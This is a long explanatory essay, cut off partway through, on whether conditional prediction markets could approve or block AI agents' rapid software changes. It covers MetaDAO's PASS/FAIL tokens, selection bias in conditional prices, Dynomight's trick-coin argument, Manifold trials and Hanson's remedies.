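# Could conditional prediction markets approve fast AI decisions without being gamed?

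## How a market could approve or block a decision

A decision market chooses between actions using bets on their results. Traders buy and sell contracts on a measurable outcome, with one set for the case where an organisation takes an action and another for the case where it does not. A published rule then turns the prices into a choice. The economist Robin Hanson proposed the idea in the 1990s as a way to run companies and, in its most ambitious form, governments. Few organisations have tried it. Software agents at AI companies now produce changes to live systems faster than a committee can read them, and a market that priced each change within the hour might approve or block them in the committee's place.

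### From a price to a choice

A prediction market trades contracts whose payouts depend on a future event. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a website stays up all week and nothing if it goes down, and it currently trades at 62 cents. A trader who thinks the site has a 70% chance of staying up will buy, because the expected payout is 70 cents. If another trader puts the chance at 50%, they will sell, because they receive 62 cents now and expect to pay out 50. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until no trader with money available sees a gain worth taking. The price can then be read as a forecast, with 62 cents meaning a chance of roughly 62% that the site stays up.

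The 62% figure is only approximate, partly because traders' money could be earning interest elsewhere. *How AI will save prediction markets*, an online essay, describes a year-long contract with an expected edge of 5% at a time when US Treasury bills pay 6%. A skilled trader would buy the bills instead, leaving the contract mispriced. The problem nearly disappears for a seven-day contract, because a week's interest on a $95 stake at 6% a year is about 11 cents. Prediction markets have a good general record of accuracy, for which *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) cites a 2013 review by Snowberg and colleagues. But a market that forecasts events accurately may still lead to a bad choice when its forecast determines the action.

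A conditional market adds a rule that the operator cancels every trade and returns the money if a stated condition fails. Suppose the website contract applies only if the company installs a new database, and a trader buys it for 90 cents. If the company installs the database, the trader collects $1 if the site stays up and loses the 90 cents if it goes down. If the company keeps the old database, the trader gets the 90 cents back whether or not the site stays up.

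The refund makes the price a conditional estimate. If *q* is the chance that the condition comes true and *c* is the chance of a good outcome when it does, someone who buys at price *p* expects to gain *q* × (*c* − *p*), because the operator undoes the trade with probability 1 − *q*. As long as *q* is above zero, this gain is positive when *p* is below *c* and negative when *p* is above it, so traders have a reason to push the price to *c*. A small *q* weakens that reason. If the company has a one in ten chance of installing the database, a trader earns on average a tenth as much from the same research as if installation were certain.

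A decision market consists of conditional markets, one for each possible action, and a decision rule. *Futarchy Details*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, gives the basic rule, which is to approve a proposal if the market's estimate of the outcome is higher with the proposal than without it. One of Hanson's examples is a company deciding whether to fire its chief executive. In one market, traders buy and sell the company's shares on condition that the executive leaves by the end of the quarter, and in the other, on condition that the executive stays. The company chooses the option with the higher share price.

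Hanson began writing about prediction markets around 1990, under the name "idea futures". The first article on decision markets came in 1999, and its main example was the effect of concealed-firearm laws on murder rates. A year later Hanson posted the first version of *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, which applied the idea to a whole government, a system Hanson calls futarchy. Citizens elect representatives, who set the goals by defining an official measure of national welfare, and decision markets choose the policies expected to raise it. For a long time almost nobody took the idea up. Overcoming Bias mentions a trial around the 2008 US presidential race. The next users it mentions are MetaDAO and a foreign government's health body that Hanson did not have permission to name, which began using decision markets at about the same time.

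### MetaDAO's PASS and FAIL tokens

MetaDAO is a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a body owned by its members and run partly or entirely by programs on a blockchain. Helius' *Futarchy and Governance*, a guide to the system, explains that anyone can submit a proposal, which must contain the instruction that the program will execute if the proposal passes. For example, the instruction might be to pay a team of developers 100,000 USDC, a digital token that tracks the dollar, from the treasury. Traders then bet on how the proposal would affect the price of META, MetaDAO's own token.

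Refunds are difficult on a blockchain because nobody can reverse a finished transaction. MetaDAO therefore splits the money before anyone trades. A trader deposits USDC in a program called a conditional vault and receives an equal number of PASS-USDC and FAIL-USDC tokens. The trader can redeem PASS-USDC for USDC only if the proposal passes, and FAIL-USDC only if it fails. Holders of META can split it in the same way, so PASS-META trades against PASS-USDC in one market and FAIL-META against FAIL-USDC in the other.

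In an example from Delphi Digital, a crypto research firm, META costs $1,000 in the ordinary market, PASS-META costs $1,100 and FAIL-META costs $900. Suppose a trader believes the proposal would lift META to $1,200. The trader deposits 1,100 USDC, receives 1,100 PASS-USDC and 1,100 FAIL-USDC, and spends all the PASS-USDC on one PASS-META. If the proposal passes, the PASS-META becomes a real META and the FAIL-USDC becomes worthless. The trader has in effect bought a META for $1,100, and gains $100 if the belief was right. If the proposal fails, the PASS-META becomes worthless, but the 1,100 FAIL-USDC turn back into 1,100 USDC, so the trader recovers the full deposit without reversing any transaction.

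The program compares time-weighted average prices over a set window, so that a brief spike cannot settle the decision. Sources describe the settings differently. Helius gives a window of ten days and requires the PASS average to exceed the FAIL average by 5%. Reflexivity Research's *MetaDAO Overview* describes a default window of three days, a margin set by each organisation that uses the service, and a cap on how far the price used in the average can move in a minute. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* uses a 3% margin in its example of a proposal to cut token rewards by 70%. With PASS at $1,100 and FAIL at $900, PASS leads by 22%, which exceeds both the 5% and 3% margins.

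Because MetaDAO's traders bet on the token's own price, the program can redeem their tokens as soon as it has made the decision, without waiting for a later measurement. Betting on price suits an organisation whose stated goal is a higher token price, but it works badly for small decisions. Helius reports the critics' point that firing a chief executive may well move a share price, while firing a division head may not. A company that wants a market to judge single software changes needs traders to bet on a narrower outcome than the company's value.

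### Two hundred changes a day

Suppose an AI company's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, propose 200 changes a day to a live system. For each change, the company opens an approve market and a hold market. Contracts in both pay $1 if the system meets its reliability target and has no serious incident in the next seven days, and nothing otherwise. Trades in the approve market count only if the company approves the change, and trades in the hold market only if it holds the change back. The company approves the change if the approve price is at least two cents higher than the hold price.

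The margin is needed because two prices will differ a little by chance. Hanson would fit a statistical model to the prices and approve the change only if he could say with enough confidence that the difference was not noise. A fixed two-point margin is a cruder version of the same precaution. It also puts the burden of proof on the change, so one that leaves reliability the same is not approved.

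On Monday morning an agent proposes a new way for the system to retry failed requests. An automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price, opens both markets at 94 cents, in line with the share of past weeks without trouble. One trader replays last month's failures with the new code, sees fewer errors, and estimates a 98% chance of a good week if the company approves the change. The trader buys 100 approve contracts for $95, an average of 95 cents each. Others also trade, and over a one-hour window the approve price averages 97 cents and the hold price 94. The gap is three points, so the company's software releases the change.

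Everyone who traded in the hold market now gets their money back. The approve market settles the following Monday, when the company measures the outcome and pays out on the contracts. If the week was good, the trader collects $100, a profit of $5. If a serious incident happened on Thursday, the contracts pay nothing and the trader loses $95, even if the incident was unrelated to retries. If the approve price had averaged only 95 cents, the gap would have been one point, and the company would have held the change and refunded the $95. The hold contracts would then have run for the seven days instead.

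By the trader's own estimate, the purchase was worth only 100 × (0.98 − 0.95) = $3 if the company approved the change, and less before anyone knew whether it would. No engineer would replay a month of failures for $3, yet the company needs somebody to do this in 400 markets a day. With a seven-day wait, some 1,400 changes are awaiting their result at any time. Hanson's own plan is much slower. In Overcoming Bias, he worries that with too many proposals "speculators won't be able to attend to them all", so that a bad one might be approved, and he suggests auctioning proposal slots at a rate of perhaps one a week or one a day.

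Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has suggested that AI traders could remove this limit. Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024) quotes his argument that a sophisticated person will not do a detailed analysis for a few hundred dollars of profit, so markets with little volume tend to work badly. An AI trader's analysis costs far less. Buterin thinks markets with as little as $10 of volume could therefore produce reasonably good information, and that any subsidy they still needed would be affordable per question. This could allow "millions of mini-markets" on decisions of low consequence. In an earlier post, quoted in The Defiant's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Synergies Between AI and Blockchains*, he ranked uses in which AIs become the players and the mechanism stays much the same among the most promising and the easiest to get right.

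Informed people do seem to be scarce. *How AI will save prediction markets* cites an analysis by Gomez-Cram and colleagues of every transaction on Polymarket, a large public prediction market, in which about 3% of accounts counted as skilled winners and took more than 30% of the gains. A market in retry code is unlikely to attract many of them. But Buterin's argument is about how much attention a market requires, and analysis that takes little effort can still be wrong.

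Buterin also sets up the contracts without refunds. One contract pays $1 if the company approves the change, and another pays $1 only if the company approves it and the week goes well. If the approval contract trades at 75 cents and the combined contract at 72.75 cents, 72.75 ÷ 75 gives 97%, the same number that a refunded contract shows directly.

### The pace of AI work, and who uses such markets

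The figure of two hundred changes a day is invented but plausible. On GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, a pull request is a proposed change that waits for someone to accept it. Agents opened 110 million of them in September 2026 alone, according to Rojas (2026), *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. Their share of all pull requests had passed 40%, up from 17% in March. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

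Writing code is different from directing the work. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports a figure Anthropic published in September that is closer to a measure of directing, and it is much lower than the figure for writing code. Anthropic's engineers still choose the work, review the changes and decide what to merge, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (WinBuzzer, 2026).

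That review becomes harder to keep up with as decisions speed up. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says 80% of its production code is Claude-written* describes one engineer who used Claude in April 2026 to ship more than 800 fixes for a single class of errors. At fifteen minutes each, 200 reviews take 50 hours, a full working day for six people. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) cites a finding by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI does more of the work, and argues that public oversight has to speed up too.

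Anthropic has responded with an automated reviewer. In the company's retrospective analysis, as reported by The Executive Brief, the reviewer caught about a third of the bugs behind past outages of the Claude website, which is useful but leaves about two thirds uncaught. A decision market would have several such reviewers bet against each other, so each would lose its stake when it was wrong, whereas a single reviewer loses nothing.

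No AI developer or regulator appears to approve or block decisions in this way today. Google, Microsoft and the CIA have tried small internal prediction markets, according to Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything*, but a prediction market only supplies a forecast, and managers still make the decision. The nearest research uses markets to check whether claims are true. In *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), language models buy and sell claims at prices posted by an automated market maker, and the paper calls existing work on the method "primarily a toy implementation". A private trial could be running somewhere, since the health body that Hanson could not name had been running one for about a year. A developer in the United States would probably not need permission to try, because the federal AI accord lets companies define their own oversight, which Wheeler (2026) criticizes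 in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*.

### What "gamed" can mean

People who worry about gaming a decision market may mean quite different failures, and fixing one does not necessarily fix the others.

Prices can mislead even when nobody cheats. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, gives the example of a $600,000 marketing campaign that has a 20% chance of being worth $1.2 million and is otherwise worth $100,000. On average it loses $280,000. But if traders learn during the trading window which kind of campaign it is, the good kind mostly passes and the bad kind mostly fails. The price of a contract that counts only if the proposal passes then mostly reflects the value of the good kind, so it can clear the margin for a campaign that nobody should have approved in advance. Traders have priced the contract correctly, but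 the price differs from the effect of the decision, which is what the company wanted to know.

A trader who doesn't care which option the company chooses can also profit by causing the worse choice. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a proof by Othman and Sandholm that this can happen in certain decision markets when the trader is fully informed. Suppose the approve price is 90 cents and the hold price is 80, and one trader knows that the true chances are 91% and 88%, a gap of three points, so the company should approve. If the trader corrects both prices, the company approves and refunds the hold trades, and the trader makes about half a cent per contract in the approve market. If the trader instead leaves the approve price alone and buys hold contracts until they reach 88.5 cents, the gap shrinks to a point and a half and the company holds the change. The trader has then paid a little over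 84 cents on average for contracts worth 88, a gain of nearly 4 cents each. Hanson finds this hard to take seriously when many traders compete, but allows that it would matter with only one trader or a cartel, and a market with $10 of volume may well have only one informed trader.

An interested trader gains or loses from the decision itself, apart from any trading profit. Examples are a supplier whose product the change installs and an attacker who wants a weakness in the live system. Manipulation is trading to secure that outside gain. The same forum post describes a proposer who asks a DAO to pay $1 million to the proposer's own consulting firm, then buys PASS tokens at 4 cents above their fair value to keep the price high enough for the proposal to pass. If other traders sell the proposer 10 million tokens, the manipulation costs $400,000 and brings in $1 million. Paying traders more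 for accuracy does not by itself deter this proposer, who accepts a trading loss to get the $1 million.

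## Why a conditional price is not the effect of a decision

Companies have more outages in weeks when they roll back a software release than in other weeks. This isn't evidence that rollbacks cause outages, because engineers roll a release back when something has already broken. But if traders bet on the number of outages in a week, and the bets count only if the company rolls back a release that week, they have to include the extra outages in the price, because they are paid based on what happens in rollback weeks.

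Statisticians distinguish P(Y given A), the chance of an outcome Y in cases where A happens, whatever the cause, from P(Y given do(A)), the chance of Y if someone intervenes to make A happen, regardless of what would otherwise have led to it. The causal effect of an action is the difference between P(Y given do(A)) and P(Y given do(not A)). The price of a refunded contract tracks P(Y given A), because the operator keeps the trades from cases where A happened and undoes the rest. Selection bias is the error this selection causes in a price, and therefore in a comparison of two prices.

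### When the decision-maker knows more than the traders

*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, gives an example where the error is easy to calculate. Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush are running for president, and a market forecasts whether North Korea will attack the United States with a nuclear weapon under each of them. Everybody agrees that the world is in one of seven equally likely states, and that the election winner does not affect the risk of attack in any of them. In four states, Kim Jong-un stays in power. Clinton wins two of these and Bush wins two, and North Korea attacks in one of each candidate's two states. In the other three states, a rival has overthrown Kim and there is no attack. Clinton wins one of these and Bush wins two.

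If somebody forced a Clinton victory in all seven states, there would be an attack in two of them, a chance of about 29%. The same is true for Bush. But Clinton actually wins in three states and suffers an attack in one, so her conditional price is 33 cents. Bush wins in four and suffers an attack in one, so his is 25. His price is eight cents lower even though the choice between them has no effect on whether there is an attack. Kim's survival makes both a Clinton victory and an attack more likely. A variable that affects both the decision and the outcome in this way is called a confounder. The traders know as much as anyone else when they bet, but Kim's fate becomes known between then and the vote.

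Traders could remove this error by betting separately on each combination of candidate and whether Kim stays in power. If he stays, the chance of an attack is one half under either candidate. Multiplying that by the four-in-seven chance that he stays gives two in seven again. But every further yes-or-no confounder doubles the number of markets, so ten confounders would need 1,024 sets of markets, and people would argue about which confounders to include.

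The same thing can happen at the AI company with 200 changes a day. Suppose a change has no effect at all. The live system is calm in 80% of weeks and under strain in the other 20%. The chance of a good week is 98% when it is calm and 78% when it is under strain, which averages to 94%. An engineer makes the decisions, treats the market as advice, and sees load figures that traders do not. The engineer approves 90% of changes when the system is calm and 30% when it is under strain. Approved changes are then followed by a good week about 96.5% of the time, and held changes about 85.3% of the time. Traders who know the engineer's habits will set the conditional prices at those levels. The prices will differ by about 11 points, several times the two-point margin, even though the change has no effect.

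Hanson, who invented decision markets, has long known about this problem. He recalls in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that he discussed it in a talk in October 1999, and his early slides, *Conditional Markets*, list it under "potential problems". In 2013 he explained that when decision-makers know things that speculators do not, a price becomes an estimate of the outcome given that hidden information.

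Hanson's later post *Decision Selection Bias* describes a case where the error reverses a decision. A board is choosing whether to dismiss its chief executive. Traders know only that the pair of share prices, one with a dismissal and one without, is equally likely to be any point inside an oval. The board knows the exact point and picks the option with the higher price. At the centre of the oval, dismissal gives the higher price. But each contract counts only in the part of the oval where the board makes the matching choice, and the average share price is higher in the part where it keeps the executive. Hanson built this as a worst case. Most of the other ovals he draws do not reverse the ranking, and he concludes that the problem is "rare overall". That would follow if real decisions resembled evenly filled ovals, but he offers no data on whether they do.

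### When prices make the choice

One possible remedy is to keep anyone with private knowledge from making the decision. Anders_H thought in 2015 that this would work in theory, because if the country commits to electing whichever candidate the market favours, Kim's fate can affect the election only through the prices. The blogger Dynomight argues that the bias would remain even then, using a bent coin as an example.

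Suppose a trader thinks a coin is equally likely to have a 20%, 40% or 60% chance of landing heads. The average is 40%, so a bet that pays $1 on heads is worth 40 cents. Now suppose the seller will measure the coin with a laser scanner after the sale, toss it only if it favours heads, and otherwise refund the bet. Only the 60% coin would be tossed, so the trader can pay up to 60 cents without expecting a loss, even though their opinion of the coin has not changed.

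A market can stand in for the scanner. Suppose the organiser tosses the coin only if the contract closes above 50 cents. If some traders know a little about the coin, the closing price will be a rough measurement of it. Say the contract closes above 50 cents in 80% of cases with the 60% coin, 30% with the 40% coin and 5% with the 20% coin. Heads then comes up in 53% of the tosses that go ahead. A trader who knows only the 40% average can pay up to 53 cents, because the trade is usually refunded when the coin is a poor one.

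Overpricing can distort a decision because it can raise one price more than another, as Dynomight's two-coin case shows. Coin A is known to land heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organiser will toss whichever coin has the higher price and cancel the other market. Coin A is more likely to land heads by one percentage point. But suppose somebody may find out which kind of coin B is before the market closes. If it always lands heads, its price rises towards $1, the organiser tosses it, and anyone who bought earlier collects. If it always lands tails, its price collapses, the organiser tosses coin A, and the buyers of B get their money back. Because of this refund, early buyers can pay more than 59 cents for B and still expect to profit.

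B's price can exceed A's even if the discovery is unlikely. Let *r* be the chance that coin B's nature comes out in time, and suppose the organiser tosses B whenever it does not. A contract on B is then worth 0.59 ÷ (1 − 0.41*r*), because the only cases excluded are those where traders learn that B always lands tails. This is 59 cents when *r* is zero and passes coin A's 60 cents once *r* exceeds about 4%. With an even chance of discovery it is 74 cents, and B's price would exceed A's even if B had only a 43% chance of being an always-heads coin. In the half of cases where no discovery comes, the organiser would then toss a coin with a 43% chance of heads instead of one with a 60% chance.

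### The test on Manifold

In the summer of 2025 Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money betting site Manifold, turned the two-coin case into a real market. Bailey announced the odds of both coins and promised to reveal the nature of coin B 24 hours before the close. The coin with the higher price would then be tossed for $1 or nothing, in Manifold's currency, and the other market would be cancelled. According to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, traders soon pushed coin B to about 90%. Another user opened further markets on the two prices to try to close the gap between them, but it remained.

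The result is what the formula predicts. With the reveal certain, a B contract is worth the full $1 to anyone who trusts the organiser. Traders priced B some thirty points above A, although they all knew that A was more likely to land heads. Such prices can therefore be badly wrong as causal estimates. The result does not show a market making a bad choice, because everybody knew what coin B was by the time the market closed. Dynomight acknowledged this, in a passage that Hanson quotes, and proposed a harsher version. Every day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 ends the market, a 2 reveals coin B, and any other number changes nothing. The end and the reveal are equally likely to come first, so coin B should trade at about 74 cents until one of them does. Half the time, the market will end first and the organiser will toss coin B without revealing it. Neither Dynomight's pages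 nor Hanson's report a real trial of this version.

Manifold's newsletter objects that the test depends on unusual conditions. Traders knew the exact odds, the organiser scheduled a revelation about one option before the close, and only the market's own prices settled the choice. The newsletter compares the result to gerrymandering, which is a real defect of elections but does not make them worthless. However, two of these conditions would be normal for fast software decisions, since test results arrive on a schedule and a company that wants speed will let software act on the prices alone. Traders usually wouldn't know the exact odds, but the trick only requires a chance that they will learn something about one option before the decision.

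A later Manifold trial went better for decision markets. A user called Tumbles played a best-of-seven match of rock-paper-scissors against the site. In each round, Tumbles chose a move and then opened three conditional markets, one for each possible reply. The site played the reply with the highest price. The other two markets were cancelled, and the chosen one stayed open until the match ended. Manifold won 4–3. A player choosing at random would win half of such matches, so the score is little evidence of whether the prices helped.

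### No payout rule repairs the price

Dynomight proved that no contract can correct for the way refunds distort what traders will pay. Let *x* be what a trader pays, *y* the closing price and *z* the outcome. The contract can pay any amount *f*(*x*, *y*, *z*), provided the trader gets *x* back whenever *y* is below a threshold *c*, since the organisation then does not act and nobody sees what would have happened if it had. Under this condition, no choice of *f* leads traders always to bid their true estimate of what the outcome would be if the organisation acted.

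The proof compares two traders who both see an even chance that the price will close above the threshold, and who both expect heads 60% of the time if it does. If it closes below, one thinks the coin would land heads 40% of the time and the other thinks 10%, so their overall estimates are 50% and 35%. But traders get their money back if the price closes below the threshold, so this disagreement doesn't affect the payments they expect. Any contract is therefore worth the same to both, and they will bid the same amount, which cannot be an honest report of both estimates.

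Dynomight's first version assumed only that the two traders expected the same average outcome above the threshold. A reader pointed out that *f* might reward something other than the average, so the corrected version assumes they agree on the full joint distribution of closing prices and outcomes there. The argument also applies when the threshold moves, for example when it is the price of another conditional market.

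The theorem rules out only a price that always equals P(Y given do(A)). A company can still choose the better action if that action has the higher price. The trick coin shows that this ranking can also fail, but the proof doesn't establish how often it will. The proof also depends entirely on the refund. An organisation that sometimes acts despite a low price can observe what happens when the price is below the threshold and pay traders based on those outcomes, which is why most proposed solutions involve making some decisions at random.

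### A campaign that passes on good news

The $600,000 marketing campaign from the Ethereum forum post is like coin B, but with a treasury's money at stake. Its value depends on whether a major exchange joins the promotion. When trading opens, nobody knows whether it will, and the chance is 20%. In *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, each $300,000 of value moves the token's price by 1%, and PASS must lead FAIL by 2%. With FAIL at 1.00, a PASS price that reflected the average loss of $280,000 would be 0.9907, and the proposal would fail. But if the proposal passes only when the exchange joins, a PASS token is worth 1.02, just enough to meet the 2% requirement.

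An organisation whose market passed the campaign only in those cases would gain $600,000 each time. It loses money when the price stays high in expectation of good news and the proposal passes before any arrives. These premature approvals also lower the PASS price, as conceded in the post. With the post's numbers, if even one in ten of the bad campaigns passes, PASS is worth about 1.01 and misses the margin, so the published example is fragile. The example is more robust if the campaign is worth $2 million with the exchange on board. The campaign then still loses $120,000 on average, but PASS is worth nearly 1.03 even when one in ten of the bad campaigns passes.

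Selection bias can also help an organisation. In the discussion under the post, a holder of Kleros's token recalls someone asking the blockchain project to hire them at an inflated salary. The direct cost might have been 1% or 2% of the token's value, but the holder would have sold PASS tokens at a 5% to 10% discount, because a project that approves such a request is probably badly run in other ways. The part of the discount beyond the direct cost is selection bias, and it makes the request harder to pass. The post's author replies that this protection works only if one bad approval predicts others, and that proposers can exploit the same bias in the opposite direction.

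### Hanson's remedies

Hanson accepts that both versions of the coin market give badly biased prices and that acting on them would be a mistake. He thinks they share an avoidable order of events, in which traders set a price, then information comes out, then somebody decides. The Korean example has the same order. His advice is to let people with inside information trade, so that the price already reflects what they know, and to announce each decision just before making it, so that traders need not fear that later news will sway it. When the right moment is uncertain, he would run a market just before each possible decision time and add waiting as a third option.

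Adding a wait option solves the trick coin problem. Tossing B at once is worth 59 cents and tossing A is worth 60. Waiting for the reveal is worth about 84 cents if the delay costs nothing, because the organiser can then toss B if it always lands heads, which has a 59% chance, and toss A otherwise. The value of the coming information is now priced in the wait contract, so it no longer inflates the price of B. For a software change, waiting another hour usually does little harm. But the company would have to run three markets for each change in each round, and traders in the wait market would have to forecast the company's later choices as well as the system's behaviour.

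Letting insiders trade would help the company whose engineer watches the load figures. If the engineer's trades move both prices to 98 cents in a calm week and to 78 in a strained one, the 11-point gap disappears. This works to the extent that the engineer is willing to trade on everything they know.

Announcing the decision time is harder to combine with time-weighted average prices. Suppose the approve price is 98 cents for fifty minutes, then drops to 93 for the last ten after a bad test result. The average is still just over 97. If the hold price is 94, the software approves a change that traders now consider harmful. The average protects against brief spikes by giving weight to old prices, which are the ones that selection bias distorts. *Decision Selection Bias* recommends measuring prices over a short, known period and paying more for information just before it begins, so that news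 comes out before the measurement rather than during it. A company that followed this advice would lose some protection against spikes.

### The bid that tips the decision

Other defenders of decision markets say that Dynomight's traders have forgotten their own influence. A trader can safely overpay for a coin if somebody better informed will decide whether the organiser tosses it, but not if the trader's own bid causes the toss. If a trader who believes the 40% figure accidentally pushes the price from 40 cents to 51 five minutes before the close, it would be absurd for the trader to reason that a price above 50 means somebody must have discovered a good coin. The trader should sell. On this view, prices are inflated for actions that are unlikely to happen, but not for an action that is about to win.

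This is right for the last bid before the close, and Dynomight grants it for a bidder who knows that no one else will follow, but it doesn't cover earlier bids. The calculation for the trick coin already assumed the worst for the buyer, that the organiser tosses coin B whenever no news comes, and the contract was still worth more than 60 cents once the chance of news passed 4%. A buyer can therefore knowingly tip the decision and still expect a profit, provided the chance of a refund is high enough. And if bids become honest only at the last moment, traders have a reason to wait until then, which leaves little time for anybody to correct a mistake.

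The forum post on gatekeepers adds that the buyer may not plan to hold the contract at all. In a market where proposals usually pass because the PASS price climbs, a well-informed trader can buy PASS tokens while they are cheap and leave an automatic order to sell just below the passing level. The trader sells at a profit before the decision if the price climbs, and gets the money back if it doesn't. A one-hour market in a software change has a very short trading window, and the post notes that short windows make this strategy more attractive because most of the price movement in them comes from news about the proposal itself.

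### Samin's defence

Mikhail Samin's reply to Dynomight, *No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw*, starts from the fact that decision-makers are unpredictable. (EDT, or evidential decision theory, recommends the action that would be the best news about the world, while causal decision theory considers only what the action causes.) If Apple's chief executive were certain to dismiss a bad designer as soon as the share price dipped, the price would not dip. It does dip because he might not notice or care. Samin estimates that when President Trump announced tariffs, share prices fell about a tenth as much as they would have if traders had expected the tariffs to stay, because traders foresaw that the government would react to the fall. Prices therefore reflect some of a decision's causal effect wherever decision-makers sometimes ignore prices.

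Making a few decisions at random removes only a little of the bias. A January 2026 essay, *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, shows that if an organisation makes a fraction ε of its decisions by coin toss, the link between approval and the underlying state of affairs shrinks to 1 − ε of its original strength. If a coin toss settled 5% of the engineer's decisions at the AI company, the gap between the two prices would fall from about 11 points to 10. Unpredictable overrides are not necessarily random either, because an executive may overrule the market based on something traders don't know, and the override then adds hidden information. Samin's fuller proposal removes the bias by keeping only the bets on the one decision in a thousand that the organisation makes at random, but traders would then have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being paid.

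### The "parasitic" charge

The coins and the Korean crisis all rely on outside news, which lets Hanson answer that a careful organiser can keep such news away. The January essay goes further than Dynomight and claims that traders will produce the bias by themselves. Its example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square, which would slightly harm national welfare. But people expect a country to build such a thing only when times are good, so buying a contract that counts only if the market approves the bull amounts to betting on good times.

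Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, welfare is 100 in good times and 50 in bad, and the bull lowers welfare by 5. If the market approves the bull 70% of the time in good times and 30% in bad, welfare averages 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 − 5 = 80 after an approval and 65 after a rejection. The approve price is therefore 15 points higher than the reject price, even though the bull lowers welfare. The market can also turn down a useful bailout for the same reason. If the bailout adds 5 but the market approves it 30% of the time in good times and 70% in bad, the approve price is 70 and the reject price is 85.

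A trader who knows that the bull is a waste cannot profit by trading on that knowledge. The approve contract pays 80 on average, so anyone who sells it for less because the bull does harm will lose money. The essay calls this a sunspot equilibrium, an economics term for a belief that has no basis except that everybody acts on it. It says the belief lasts because it saves traders money. Somebody who learns that bad times are coming could sell both contracts, but one of the two trades will be refunded, and the money behind it will have earned nothing. If approval goes with good times, the trader can put everything into the contract that is more likely to count. The essay calls the equilibrium "parasitic" because traders keep these gains while the organisation pays for the bulls.

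This model is incomplete because it assumes the 70% and 30% instead of deriving them from trading. If the prices were 80 and 65, the organisation would always build the bull, even in bad times, so approval would not be evidence about the economy. Approval can remain a sign of prosperity only if news about the economy still reaches the market between the trade and the decision and changes the result. This is the same order of events as Hanson's, with the traders' private knowledge as the news.

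The argument about idle money is also weaker than it looks, because it depends on how the market takes deposits. MetaDAO's vault turns one deposit into both PASS and FAIL money, so a trader with bad news about the economy can sell in both markets with the same dollars. Both prices then fall, and the gap between them does not change. The argument still has some force in a thin market, where not everyone who knows something will bother to trade on it in both markets, so the closing prices will not reflect all that traders know. The essay's formula gives the largest bias when good and bad times are about equally likely and approval is strong evidence of which is coming. If everyone already knows whether times are good or bad, the bias is small, but the essay notes that an organisation then hardly needs a market.

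The essay's evidence from practice comes from Ford, which ran internal markets in the mid-2000s on whether customers would like a proposed feature if Ford tested it in conventional market research. The economists Cowgill and Zitzewitz later found that contracts with low and middling prices were far too optimistic, and that features trading below their starting price never reached the required level of interest. The essay attributes this to selection bias, since a trader who thinks an in-car vacuum cleaner is a silly idea may reason that if Ford tests it, somebody at Ford must know better. That explanation is possible, but Ford's managers chose which features to test, so the case resembles the example of the engineer's load figures and is weak evidence about markets whose prices determine the decision. Cowgill and Zitzewitz also learned that Ford had not shown some of the features to customers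 and may have unwound those markets instead of paying out zero. If so, part of the measured optimism is an error in the records.

### How large the bias would be for 200 changes a day

The calculation for the bull also applies to the AI company. If a change has no effect, the gap between its approve and hold prices equals the difference in outcomes between calm and strained weeks, multiplied by the difference between the share of approved changes that fall in calm weeks and the share of held changes that do. If outcomes differ by 20 points, the company's two-point margin exceeds the bias only when the difference in shares is under ten percentage points. In the engineer's case, that difference was 56 percentage points. Most single changes to a large system probably shift the chance of a good week by less than a point, so even a modest bias can be much larger than the effect the market is meant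 to measure.

The bias should be small on an ordinary day if software acts directly on the prices and traders see the same load figures and test results as the company's staff. A week when the system is under strain then lowers both prices alike, and traders learn nothing more about the state of the system from an approval.

Overrides would again make the difference between the two prices a poor measure of the decision's effect. If the company freezes all releases whenever an incident begins during the trading hour, and counts the frozen changes as held, then trades in the approve market will stand only in weeks that started without an incident. The weeks that started with one will all count towards the hold market, and traders will price both markets accordingly. The company can avoid this by cancelling both markets when it declares a freeze, so that both prices refer to weeks without a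 freeze.

Late test results are the more likely problem, because they make an uncertain change behave like coin B. Suppose a change is equally likely to be very good, with a 99% chance of a good week, or poor, with an 85% chance. Its average is 92%, below the 94% for holding it back, so the company should not release it untested. Suppose also that there is an 80% chance that a test will show within the hour whether the change is good or poor. If the test goes badly, the approve price falls, the company holds the change and the buyers get their money back. The approve contract is therefore worth 96.7 cents before the result is in, which is enough to clear the margin. One time in five the test runs late, the price is still 96.7 cents when the hour ends, and the software releases a change that everybody expects to make things worse. The bias exceeds the margin once the chance of a timely result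 is above about 73%, so a company with a fast and fairly reliable test system is more exposed than one whose tests never finish in time. The company can protect itself by opening the market only after the tests have finished, but this makes the decision slower.

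## Can traders be paid to be honest when their forecasts choose the action?

Selection bias can distort a conditional price even when every trader bets honestly. Traders can also profit by misreporting their beliefs, as in the earlier example, where a trader bought hold contracts until the company held back a good change. Whether the company can remove this incentive depends on how it pays for forecasts.

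### Scores that reward an honest forecast

A scoring rule sets what a forecaster receives for each combination of forecast and outcome. Some obvious rules reward exaggeration. Suppose the company pays a dollar multiplied by the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Someone who believes a good week is 80% likely expects 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68 cents for reporting 80%, but 80 cents for reporting 100%.

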